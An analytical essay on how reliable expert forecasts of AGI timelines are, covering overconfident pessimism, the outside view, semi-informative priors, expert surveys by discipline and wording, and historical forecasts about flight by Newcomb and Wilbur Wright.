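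1. The scientist claims to know little about the future of technology.
2. She also sets a firm lower bound on the date of one technology.
3. Nobody can consistently do both.

Muehlhauser first accused these scientists of both inconsistency and overconfidence. A commenter asked how he could know they were overconfident without counting the pessimistic forecasts that had come true. If scientists make a hundred forecasts of "not within fifty years" and are 95% sure of each, about five should fail, and a list of famous failures would consist of those five. Muehlhauser accepted the point and withdrew the accusation of overconfidence, but kept the one of inconsistency.

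That charge is too strong. A person can know very little about when a technology will arrive and still be fairly sure that it won't be soon, if her uncertainty covers thousands of years. Suppose she is 95% sure that it is more than fifty years away and, having no particular schedule in mind, assumes the same chance of success every year. That chance is about 0.1%, and her median is about 675 years away. Her view is consistent, but only if she accepts that median. If she thinks a hundred years is a better median, the same assumption gives a 29% chance of success within fifty. To rule out the first fifty years, she needs a reason to think that the yearly chance is lower then than in the next fifty, which requires knowing something about the future.

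Sometimes there is good reason to count a specialist's confidence. Muehlhauser suggests that a forecaster could build a model with many parts and check each against data, and that a negative forecast from such a model would deserve more trust. The scientists he talked to may have had good reasons they didn't give him.

He offers several explanations for the habit. One is the mistake he attributes to Wilbur Wright, who took his own lack of a solution as a sign that flight was far off. Scientific training also teaches people to doubt bold claims, and "AI will not arrive soon" feels like doubt because it is phrased negatively, though it is a bold claim too. Technologies such as fusion may also feel distant in time because they are abstract and unfamiliar. One commenter thought the main cause was social, because scientists who wrongly say "soon" look like mere enthusiasts but lose no prestige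 for wrongly saying "not soon".

If the commenter is right, a professor's "not for fifty years" has the same flaw as a chief executive's "within five", because both people would say much the same whatever the evidence. Another commenter pointed out that people make the same mistake about bad events, going from "nobody can predict an earthquake" to "there won't be one". Pessimism about technology therefore can't be the only cause.

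### Far off until it arrives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has a related argument. Before flight or atomic energy arrived, he wrote, each "looked fifty years off or impossible", whether it was really a hundred years away or five. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Specialists judge the distance to a goal largely by whether they can see how to reach it.
2. Most of them can't see how until shortly before somebody succeeds.
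3. So they will say "decades" with the same conviction when the goal is decades away and when it is two years away.

He gives two reasons for the second premise. The first is that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and most specialists aren't among them. The second is that specialists judge difficulty by the tools they have now. In 2017 Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years it takes before a graduate student can do in a week everything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five.

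A commenter under *Overconfident Pessimism* objected that Yudkowsky had chosen his examples selectively, since five years before the first moon landing, people correctly expected it within a few years. Muehlhauser replied that Yudkowsky hadn't meant to describe every technology. He added that people who followed computer chess had been able to predict that machines would surpass humans before 2000. By the time of these predictions, both goals mostly required steady work rather than new insight. The second premise seems to hold better for goals that need insight, but specialists often disagree about which kind of goal they face.

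Even when a technology depends on insight, a forecast of "fifty years" made shortly before the breakthrough isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the one that succeeds, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20. A forecaster who says "about twenty more" just before the successful roll has therefore not made a mistake. Neither had Wilbur Wright when he said fifty years, if he meant it as a median.

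Yudkowsky has some evidence that specialists are less sure than they sound. At a conference, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. One said that no program would get 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense on which the best result was then 50–60%. A few months later a program reached about 70%, which was still consistent with the forecast. This is one anecdote from someone who has taken a side in the dispute. But a listener can easily ask the same question, and a specialist who is sure about the next thirty years should be able to answer it.

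Yudkowsky concludes that AGI will have no "fire alarm". He thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks no result in AI will make it socially safe to say that AGI is near, because people will always be able to explain the result away.

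The smoke experiment applies to technology forecasts only by analogy, and parts of that analogy have held up better than others. Since 2025 several laboratory heads have said publicly that AGI is near, so the claim no longer makes a person seem eccentric, though people still dispute every sign of it. The experiment also suggests a problem with counting confident experts, because if specialists take their tone from one another, the agreement of ten may be little more evidence than the opinion of one.

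### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky thought that detailed knowledge of a project could itself lead a forecaster astray. They contrasted an internal approach, which works from the details of the case, with an external one, now usually called the outside view. Their argument also has three premises:

1. People who forecast from the details of a project tend to put the date too early.
2. The outcomes of similar projects are a better starting point.
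3. Similar projects exist.

They called the tendency in the first premise the planning fallacy. Scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take even after missing many earlier deadlines, and a 1970 study found a similar bias in engineers' estimates of repair times at power stations. The bias often appears even when people are penalized for underestimating, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation. Part of the cause is that people consider possible delays one at a time and find each unlikely, even when at least one is likely to happen. If 20 things could each delay a building, and each has a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. People seldom add a large enough margin, because they stay too close to their first figure.

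The planning fallacy, which makes predicted dates too early, may apply to different work from overconfident pessimism, which makes them too late. People who have a plan underestimate the steps in it, and people without one may take that as a sign that the goal is far away. A specialist could make both mistakes about the same technology at different stages.

For the second premise Kahneman and Tversky give a formula, which is also an answer to how much a specialist's opinion should count. Start with the average outcome for the class of similar cases, and move towards the specialist's estimate by a fraction ρ, the correlation between past estimates of this kind and what happened:

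corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (specialist's estimate − class average)

The range also narrows, to √(1 − ρ²) times its width for the whole class. Suppose similar technologies took 40 years on average, and a specialist says 10. If ρ is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 31 years, and the range is only about 5% narrower than the range for the class. If ρ is 0.9, the estimate is 13 years and the range is 56% narrower. The correction depends on ρ, which comes from her field's record rather than her own confidence, and hardly anyone knows ρ for distant technologies. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

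Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for ordinary projects. In *Planning Fallacy* he says that an outside-view estimate will sound "hideously long" and ignore everything special about the task, but will still be right.

### Which cases are similar?

The third premise is the hardest to defend for a new technology, as Kahneman and Tversky themselves conceded. They gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a problem with few or no relevant past cases, where an expert has to rely on the details. They suggested that a planner with a novel product could at least compare the percentage by which other projects went over budget, but this only works if there is a budget or schedule.

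Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, tried to find comparison classes for AGI anyway. He counts each year since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, as a failed attempt. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in X, n years have since passed without success, and failures lower the estimate at the rate he prefers, the chance of success in the next m years is

m / (X − 1 + n + m)

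His forecast runs from the end of 2020 to 2036, so n is 64 and m is 16. Each of his four comparison classes suggests a different X, and the table applies the formula to all four.

| Comparison class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tries to build: lower bound | 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% |
| The same class: conservative estimate | 1 in 300 | 4% |
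| The same class: optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 12% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1 in 130 | at most 8% |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | at most 1 in 100 | at most 9% |

The highest and lowest estimates come from the same class and differ by a factor of more than twenty. Davidson considers this class the most relevant, but he built it from 11 past successes, with a median time of 75 years, and had to guess how many failures were missing. The conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least relevant because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. Forecasters apparently can't have a comparison class that both has good data and resembles the problem.

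The estimate also depends on how effort is measured. With middling assumptions, it is 4% if effort is measured in calendar years, 8% if measured in researchers' work, and 15% if measured in computing power. Davidson's overall figure was 8%, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

An example in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* shows how strange the results can be. Laplace's rule, an old formula for estimating chances from scratch, starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year and gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If the forecaster also starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, decades of failure raise that to 92%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to 1.6%. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejects the method as useless because AGI has no clear "first trial" whose chance anyone could estimate. Davidson replies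 that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a reasonable spread of probabilities and needn't exist.

He also left out everything specific about how AI was progressing, and meant others to add it. By 2026 there was a great deal to add, much of it from specialists. Forecasters who use the outside view therefore still need specialists' judgement. The outside view gives a starting point that a specialist has to argue against, and for AGI even the starting point depends on the forecaster's choices.

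### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, would reject both the specialist's date and the comparison class. His argument, from an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, can take this form:

1. The future course of a technology depends on knowledge that nobody has yet.
2. Nobody can predict new knowledge, because predicting it would mean already having it.
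3. So nobody can predict that course.

Deutsch's example is energy. A forecaster in 1900 couldn't have allowed for nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could be a source of energy. She also couldn't have foreseen that an environmental movement would later turn people against nuclear power.

The first premise is false for goals that need only long, routine work. The second is convincing about the content of an idea but not about its timing. Nobody in 2012 could have written down the proofs of the next ten conjectures that mathematicians would settle, but Hisano and Sornette could estimate how often mathematicians settle one. The argument therefore needs another premise to rule out probabilities as well as certainty.

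Zender quotes Deutsch as denying that a good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it. Deutsch told Walker that a probability is legitimate only when a good explanation supplies it. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth because they understand the orbits. Nobody has a comparable theory of how often people have ideas, so on his view the past rate for conjectures is not a reliable guide to the next decade.

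That is a good reason to distrust old rates, and mathematicians already have another in AI. But it is an argument against using probabilities only if they are meant to describe a mechanism in the world. A forecaster can also use them to express how much she knows, and others can score them without a theory of where ideas come from. An investor who refuses to put a probability on fusion still has to decide whether to fund it. When Walker asked Deutsch about using probabilities to make decisions, Deutsch said he wasn't aware of any quarrel with it.

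Deutsch doesn't reject every dated forecast. He praised a Cold War book whose author argued that the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984, and noted that the date was off by only about five years. The author's explanation of why the system couldn't last was what counted for him. By the same standard, a laboratory head who says "within five years" and a professor who says "not for fifty" both need to explain why, and speaking confidently doesn't make either forecast more credible.

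### Observations that would decide between the sides

Testing for overconfident pessimism would require collecting every forecast of "not soon" when specialists make it, including those that turn out to be right. If the forecasters give a median of fifty years and assume a constant yearly chance of success, about 13% of the goals should be met within ten years. If a third were met by then, the specialists would have been too pessimistic, and Muehlhauser could reinstate his original accusation. If only 2% were, they would have been too optimistic.

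Asking laboratory staff and well-informed outsiders the same questions on the same day, for one, five and ten years ahead, would show how much inside knowledge helps. If the staff's main advantage is access to unpublished results, their forecasts should be clearly more accurate than the outsiders' at one year and hardly more accurate at ten. Comparing the staff's public forecasts with their anonymous ones would give some idea of how much commercial interest shifts their dates.

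A referee would have to choose the comparison classes for the outside view before anyone knew the outcomes, since afterwards people could pick whichever class had worked. Specialists should then get better Brier scores than a forecast based only on the class. When specialists give narrow ranges, the outcomes should fall within them as often as those specialists claim, and their medians should be closer to the truth than those of their more hesitant colleagues. If the medians are no closer, confidence has added nothing, even if the specialists as a group beat the outsiders.

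Testing Deutsch's claim requires a record of forecasts about goals that depended on new ideas. It would be hard to maintain that the probabilities were meaningless if, across many technologies and several decades, about 20% of the goals that forecasters called 20% likely were achieved, and about 60% of those they called 60% likely. If the two groups of goals were achieved equally often, Deutsch would have a strong case.

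## Whether AI timelines differ by professional background

A questionnaire should show within a few weeks whether engineers, physicists and mathematicians give different dates for human-level AI, although finding out whether their forecasts come true takes years. Researchers have polled experts on the subject since at least 1972, but most of those experts were computer scientists, and researchers usually combine the few answers from other disciplines with the rest.

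### A survey that recorded disciplines

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a poll that asked people for their discipline. They invited 549 people from four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31%) replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a system that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it existed.

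| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date (50%) | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 2080 |
| People at two conferences on general AI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 2070 |

The dates don't clearly depend on whether respondents were theorists or did technical work. The first group was the most theoretical, with few members doing technical work, but its median date was only two years earlier than those of the Greek and most-cited researchers. Most of the general-AI group did technical work, and that group gave the earliest median date. It also had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the answers, which helps explain why the median for the whole survey was 2040.

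Some sceptics did not take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told them the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 other non-respondents and got three more answers, too few to show whether non-respondents disagreed with respondents.

Each respondent also chose a main academic discipline. Computer science was chosen by 107 people, philosophy by 20, psychology or cognitive science by 14, "Mathematics/Physics" by 10 and engineering other than computing by 6. The paper contains no forecasts by discipline. Müller and Bostrom put the raw answers on a website, so a reader could calculate them, but could not separate mathematicians from physicists. Respondents also gave their current discipline, so a physicist who had moved into AI would probably have chosen computer science.

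### What ten people and six people can show

The bigger obstacle is the size of the groups. People's answers range from a few years to centuries, so it makes sense to compare them as ratios, using the natural logarithm of the number of years until HLMI. If this logarithm has a standard deviation σ of 1, about two-thirds of people answer within a factor of 2.7 of the typical figure, which is between 11 and 82 years for a typical figure of 30.

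With 10 people in one group and 6 in the other, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

σ × √(1/10 + 1/6) ≈ 0.52

For a survey to detect a difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That is 1.45 on the logarithmic scale, and e^1.45 is a little over 4. If the engineers' typical answer were 20 years, the typical answer among the mathematicians and physicists would have to be about 85. (A stricter calculation that allows for such small samples puts the ratio closer to 5.)

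A standard deviation of 1 may even be too low. If the answers follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for waiting times, then

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

In Müller and Bostrom's whole sample, the median was about 27 years away and the mean about 68. This gives a σ of about 1.4, which raises the detectable difference to more than sevenfold. The answer options ran to the year 5000, and a few people who chose very distant years may have inflated this σ. Among the most-cited researchers, the same formula gives a σ just below 1.

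If the mathematicians and physicists really expected to wait one and a half times as long as the engineers, the survey would have about a 12% chance of detecting the difference. The gap in the sample would have to be at least 2.75-fold to pass the threshold, so any gap that passed would overstate the true one. A finding of no difference would be just as weak, because two groups of this size could have the same average even if the true waiting times differed by a factor of two.

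Larger groups can reveal smaller differences. Comparing the 107 computer scientists with the 62 people from all other disciplines would reliably reveal about a 1.6-fold difference. AI Impacts, a project that studies expert opinion on AI, reports in *Group Differences in AI Predictions* that survey data from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Müller and Bostrom worked, suggest that computer scientists and other academics have similar views, but it didn't examine the data in detail. Even the ten-year gap between the general-AI group and the most-cited researchers could be due to chance, because it amounts to a ratio of 1.4, and groups of 72 and 29 would reliably reveal only a ratio of about 1.9 or more.

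Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, 60–80%, of the risk that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. These are estimates of risk, so they imply little about a median date. They are also poor evidence about mathematicians in general, because they come from only three people, who work at the same university and may have influenced one another.

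### Specialists, futurists and forecasters

The gaps are much wider in a collection of public predictions that AI Impacts sorted by the kind of person who made them. For each prediction, AI Impacts worked out the first year the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for researchers working on general AI, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else.

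These figures are less comparable than they look, because people made the predictions over at least 12 years and nobody put the same question to all of them. People who publish a date may also differ from colleagues who don't. But the futurists were as optimistic as the general-AI researchers, despite presumably having less technical knowledge. Both groups clearly have a strong interest in advanced AI, which may matter more here than what they studied.

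The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, puts the same questions to different groups. The experts on its monthly survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys the public and superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

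Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. AGI meant a commercial system that could beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute's account doesn't break these results down by occupation, so it can't show whether the computer scientists disagreed with the economists.

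For a nearer goal, the public gave a later date than the other two groups. Experts expected AI to succeed by 2030 at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters expected this by 2028, while the public's median was 2037. The AI experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar dates on both questions.

The experts' date of 2050 is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's answers, they imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The question was also about what the panel would agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected a similar confusion over a different result. The institute had reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would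 choose that description.

### Wording, region and the year of the survey

Changes in wording can produce larger gaps than any of these surveys found between groups of specialists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) analysed a 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers, 15% of those invited. Their median forecasts were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

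The HLMI question was about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 1,714 respondents answered it. The labour question was about every occupation, and 774 answered it. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they aren't, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the labour question, people had to give dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made the whole goal seem harder. Some may also have imagined employers replacing their staff, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

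A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the probability of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the probability of success within each of three periods. The median estimate was 17 years when they fixed the probabilities and 34 years when they fixed the periods. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they combined the two with equal weight.

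Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in an earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In 2019 and early 2020 they wrote to 2,652 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 524 who replied (20%), 289 gave usable HLMI forecasts, and the overall median was 2060. They reported that timelines were 57% shorter when respondents were asked for years at fixed probabilities rather than probabilities at fixed years. Researchers with first degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with first degrees from North America.

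These two percentages seem too large. They look like coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of the waiting time, where a coefficient of −0.57 multiplies the wait by e^(−0.57), a reduction of about 43%. The same conversion puts the regional difference at 38% or 39%. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing these results to mention that none would remain significant after a correction for testing many factors at once. When they put personal background and question wording into the same model, only the wording remained significant.

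Grace and colleagues also found a regional difference. People who took their first degrees in Asia predicted HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. The reason could be what Asian universities teach, attitudes to technology in those countries, or which graduates go on to publish in AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, people with Asian first degrees were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier overall date.

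Forecast dates also change from one survey to the next. The median forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had much the same opinions as the whole sample. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of AI Impacts' next survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median forecast was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

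The table gives the main gaps as ratios of waiting times, for comparison with the fourfold difference that would show up between groups of 10 and 6.

| Comparison | Longer wait ÷ shorter wait | Did researchers assign people at random? |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts and superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | 1.1 | no |
| Most-cited AI researchers and general-AI researchers (Müller and Bostrom) | 1.4 | no |
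| The 2022 and 2023 surveys (Grace and colleagues) | 1.5 | no |
| First degrees from North America and from Asia (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.6 | no |
| Fixed periods and fixed probabilities (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.8 | yes |
| Fixed periods and fixed probabilities (Grace and colleagues) | 2.0 | yes |
| All occupations and all tasks (Grace and colleagues) | 3.9 | yes |

The three largest ratios come from question wording. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the people can't plausibly explain these ratios. If one team surveyed engineers about tasks and another surveyed mathematicians about occupations, the mathematicians could easily seem to think AI was four times as far off, even if the two professions agreed completely. Readers may not notice which question a date answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* presents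 evidence that the date for tasks has been reported far more widely than the date for occupations.

A more recent poll gave much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. That is more than a decade earlier than 2042, but these respondents answered almost two years later and were asked about a system that only had to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The sample is too small to show how much each difference contributed.

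The same poll is some evidence against inferring when people expect AGI from how they reason about it. Of the researchers polled, 66% said that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% said it needed a fundamental discovery. These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% must have held both views.

### Why a gap between professions might not come from training

If a good survey found that physicists expect AGI sooner than mathematicians do, the difference might come from their education, or from optimists being more likely to enter some fields. AI Impacts points out that this selection would make a field look optimistic even if its members' forecasts were no more biased than anyone else's before they joined.

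The effect can be large even if the field teaches its members nothing. Suppose a population of equally knowledgeable students gives estimates with a median of 40 years and the same spread as before. If students with below-median estimates are twice as likely as the others to enter a small field, the median in that field will be 29 years. The ratio of 40 to 29 is about 1.4, the same as the ratio between Müller and Bostrom's most-cited researchers and their general-AI group. If only the tenth with the shortest estimates enter, the median drops to just under 8 years.

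Conference surveys also depend on who chooses to attend. Müller and Bostrom report a vote at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, which asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% said it would take more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on general AI gave 2045 as their median estimate for when AI would do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The different questions may explain some of the gap, but people who think general AI is impossible also have little reason to attend a conference about building it.

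Employers could also produce a gap. The laboratory heads who said in early 2025 that AGI was two to five years away were far more optimistic than the researchers who had answered AI Impacts a month earlier. But they also had a commercial interest, more inside information and their own definitions. Surveys of published authors do little to separate these influences. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' latest sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. If those companies hire more physicists than mathematicians, a difference between employers will look like a difference between professions.

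Definitions can have the same effect if one profession tends to understand "AGI" more broadly than another. The surveys also use different definitions. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines could do most human professions, Zhang and colleagues asked about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and Grace and colleagues asked about every task. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work but sets a limit on cost.

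### A survey that would isolate training

A better survey would compare people who studied different subjects but now do similar work. AI researchers would suit this comparison because many have degrees in engineering, physics or mathematics. The questionnaire would ask for the subject of every degree, with separate boxes for mathematics and physics, and for the respondent's current job and employer. Everyone would answer anonymously, in the same month, about the same list of tasks. The researchers would still vary the wording at random, but within each discipline, so that the effect of wording couldn't be mistaken for a difference between disciplines.

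A survey with about 130 respondents in each discipline would reliably reveal a 1.5-fold difference, assuming a standard deviation of 1 and correcting for three comparisons. At a response rate of 15%, it would have to invite about 870 people from each discipline. AI Impacts already writes to around 20,000 researchers, so it may be able to find enough people in each. Detecting a 1.25-fold difference would take about 420 respondents per discipline.

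This design accounts for employers and definitions but not for selection, because physics may attract different people from engineering. To measure selection, researchers would have to ask students for their timelines before their first lecture and again when they graduate. Suppose the median for physics students falls from 30 years to 24, while the median for engineering students falls from 20 to 16. Physics students expect to wait 1.5 times as long both times, so their courses have added nothing to the relative gap, and something that affected everyone, such as news about AI, has probably shortened both estimates. If the ratio grew from 1.5 to 2, training would be a plausible cause. A university that filled some of its places by lottery would provide better evidence, because chance would decide who studied which subject.

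Such a study would lose many participants. When Zhang and colleagues tried to follow up 352 people from a 2016 survey, only 84 replied, and they could match just 49 to their earlier HLMI forecasts. Among those 49, the median forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, which could have been chance. At that rate, a study of students would need to start with more than 900 people in each subject to end with 130.

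The questionnaire should also ask whether the remaining work consists of known tasks, depends on a trend continuing, or needs an idea that nobody has had. If physicists and mathematicians gave different dates only when they disagreed about this, their training would affect their view of the remaining work more than how they turn that view into a date. Asking the same people about fusion power and a famous conjecture would show whether the difference extends beyond AI. A mathematician who puts AGI far off but expects fusion soon doesn't have a general habit of giving late dates.

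## The record of forecasts in flight, nuclear energy and quantum computing

The dates people give in surveys can be checked only against later events. The best-known failures come from flight and nuclear energy, where eminent scientists dismissed advances that came a few years later. Many of their original statements survive, so it's possible to check what each person ruled out and why, and whether people with one kind of training did better than the others.

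### Newcomb's case against flying machines

In September 1901 the astronomer and mathematician Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, argued from geometry that no known material would let a flying machine carry a man. Suppose an inventor builds two machines to the same design, one of them twice as long, wide and thick as the other. The larger machine has eight times the volume, and therefore eight times the weight, but only four times the wing surface. If L is the length of the machine,

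weight ÷ wing area ∝ L³ ÷ L² = L

so every square metre of wing has to hold up more weight as the machine grows. Newcomb added that the larger engine would have less than eight times the power of the smaller one. He saw the same limit in animals, since most fliers are small insects and the largest, the condor, is said to struggle into the air after a heavy meal. The first successful flying machine, he concluded, would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

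The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine twice as large can hold itself up by flying about 41% faster. If drag stays the same fraction of weight, the power needed per kilogram rises by the same proportion. A machine ten times as large needs about 3.2 times the speed and power per kilogram. This is a handicap, but a lighter engine can make up for it.

Engines were getting lighter. Introducing Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), the engineer Octave Chanute said that the lightest steam motor had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, and that much had changed since. The Wrights' 1903 petrol engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower. Engineers could also make engines of a few hundred horsepower that weighed less per horsepower than engines of one or two, the reverse of what Newcomb assumed.

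Newcomb also made the mistake of relying on the material for stiffness. He wanted a metal so stiff and light that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as rigid as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs only slightly more than a ton, but it bends. The Wrights got stiffness from the shape of the structure instead. They stretched cloth over wooden frames and joined two such wings with struts and wires, much as a bridge builder makes a rigid truss from thin bars.

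One part of Newcomb's forecast was already false when he made it. In 1896 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-driven model for roughly a kilometre. The model weighed about 11 kilograms, far more than anything a watchmaker would build.

Newcomb returned to the subject in an essay written after Langley's attempt to launch a full-sized machine with a pilot failed in October 1903, and later reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). In it he answered an objection from Alexander Graham Bell, who had pointed out that an inventor could avoid the scaling law by changing the design, so that a large machine amounted to many small ones joined together. Newcomb agreed, and wrote that he limited the law to machines "of different sizes on the same model throughout". He admitted that if one tiny machine could lift a button, ten thousand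 might lift a man, but he asked how anyone would combine their forces.

Newcomb conceded this but still claimed that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. He considered this as completely demonstrated as any physical fact could be. He drew his conclusion about every conceivable design from a premise about one design built at different sizes. The Wrights flew that December. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opened with Newcomb's claim.

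Newcomb thought that flight needed "a great discovery, not a great invention", such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, he believed an insight was missing and named the wrong one. He also used an outside view, writing that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover some agency those predecessors had no idea of. The petrol engine might count as such an agency, so the rule may be sound even though Newcomb drew the wrong conclusion from it.

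The same reasoning led Newcomb to a better forecast for airships. A balloon's lift grows with its volume, so larger balloons have an advantage. He thought that an airship at least 200 feet across might outrun an Atlantic liner, and within a decade Zeppelins were carrying paying passengers.

### What Wilbur Wright expected

Wilbur Wright, a bicycle maker with no university training, left several conflicting forecasts about flight. People usually cite his remark that men would not fly for fifty years as evidence that even inventors can't foresee success.

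In a May 1900 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1900) described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". He thought flight needed skill more than machinery, because buzzards can soar without flapping. In the summer of 1901, the brothers' new glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. *Not within a Thousand Years*, a page on that season's experiments, gives Wilbur's written account, in which he predicted that men would fly some day but not within the brothers' lifetime. Orville later remembered the phrase as "not within a thousand years", and Time magazine has printed that version as Wilbur's prediction. Wilbur was 34 and Orville about 30, so "not within our lifetime" means close to fifty years, not a thousand.

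On 18 September 1901, only weeks after the glider trials, Wilbur lectured to the Western Society of Engineers. In a passage reproduced in *The Wright Brothers*, he divided the problem into building the wings, driving the machine forward, and balancing and steering it in the air. He said inventors had already solved the first two to a certain extent, and the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody had worked out balance and steering. He gave no date, but he named only one problem still to be solved, which is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that success was half a century away. On the same occasion, Chanute expressed only "some hope" that people would eventually fly for some limited purposes.

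In October 1903, Wilbur noted Langley's failure in another letter to Chanute (1903) and added that it "seems to be our turn to throw now". The brothers made their first powered flights on 17 December.

Wilbur told the fifty-year story in Paris in November 1908. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he added that the shock of being so wrong had made him refrain from all prediction ever since. But on January 1 of that year, in another letter to Chanute (1908), he had repeated his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He pointed out that two years earlier, three enthusiasts had predicted that somebody in France would surpass the Wrights within three months.

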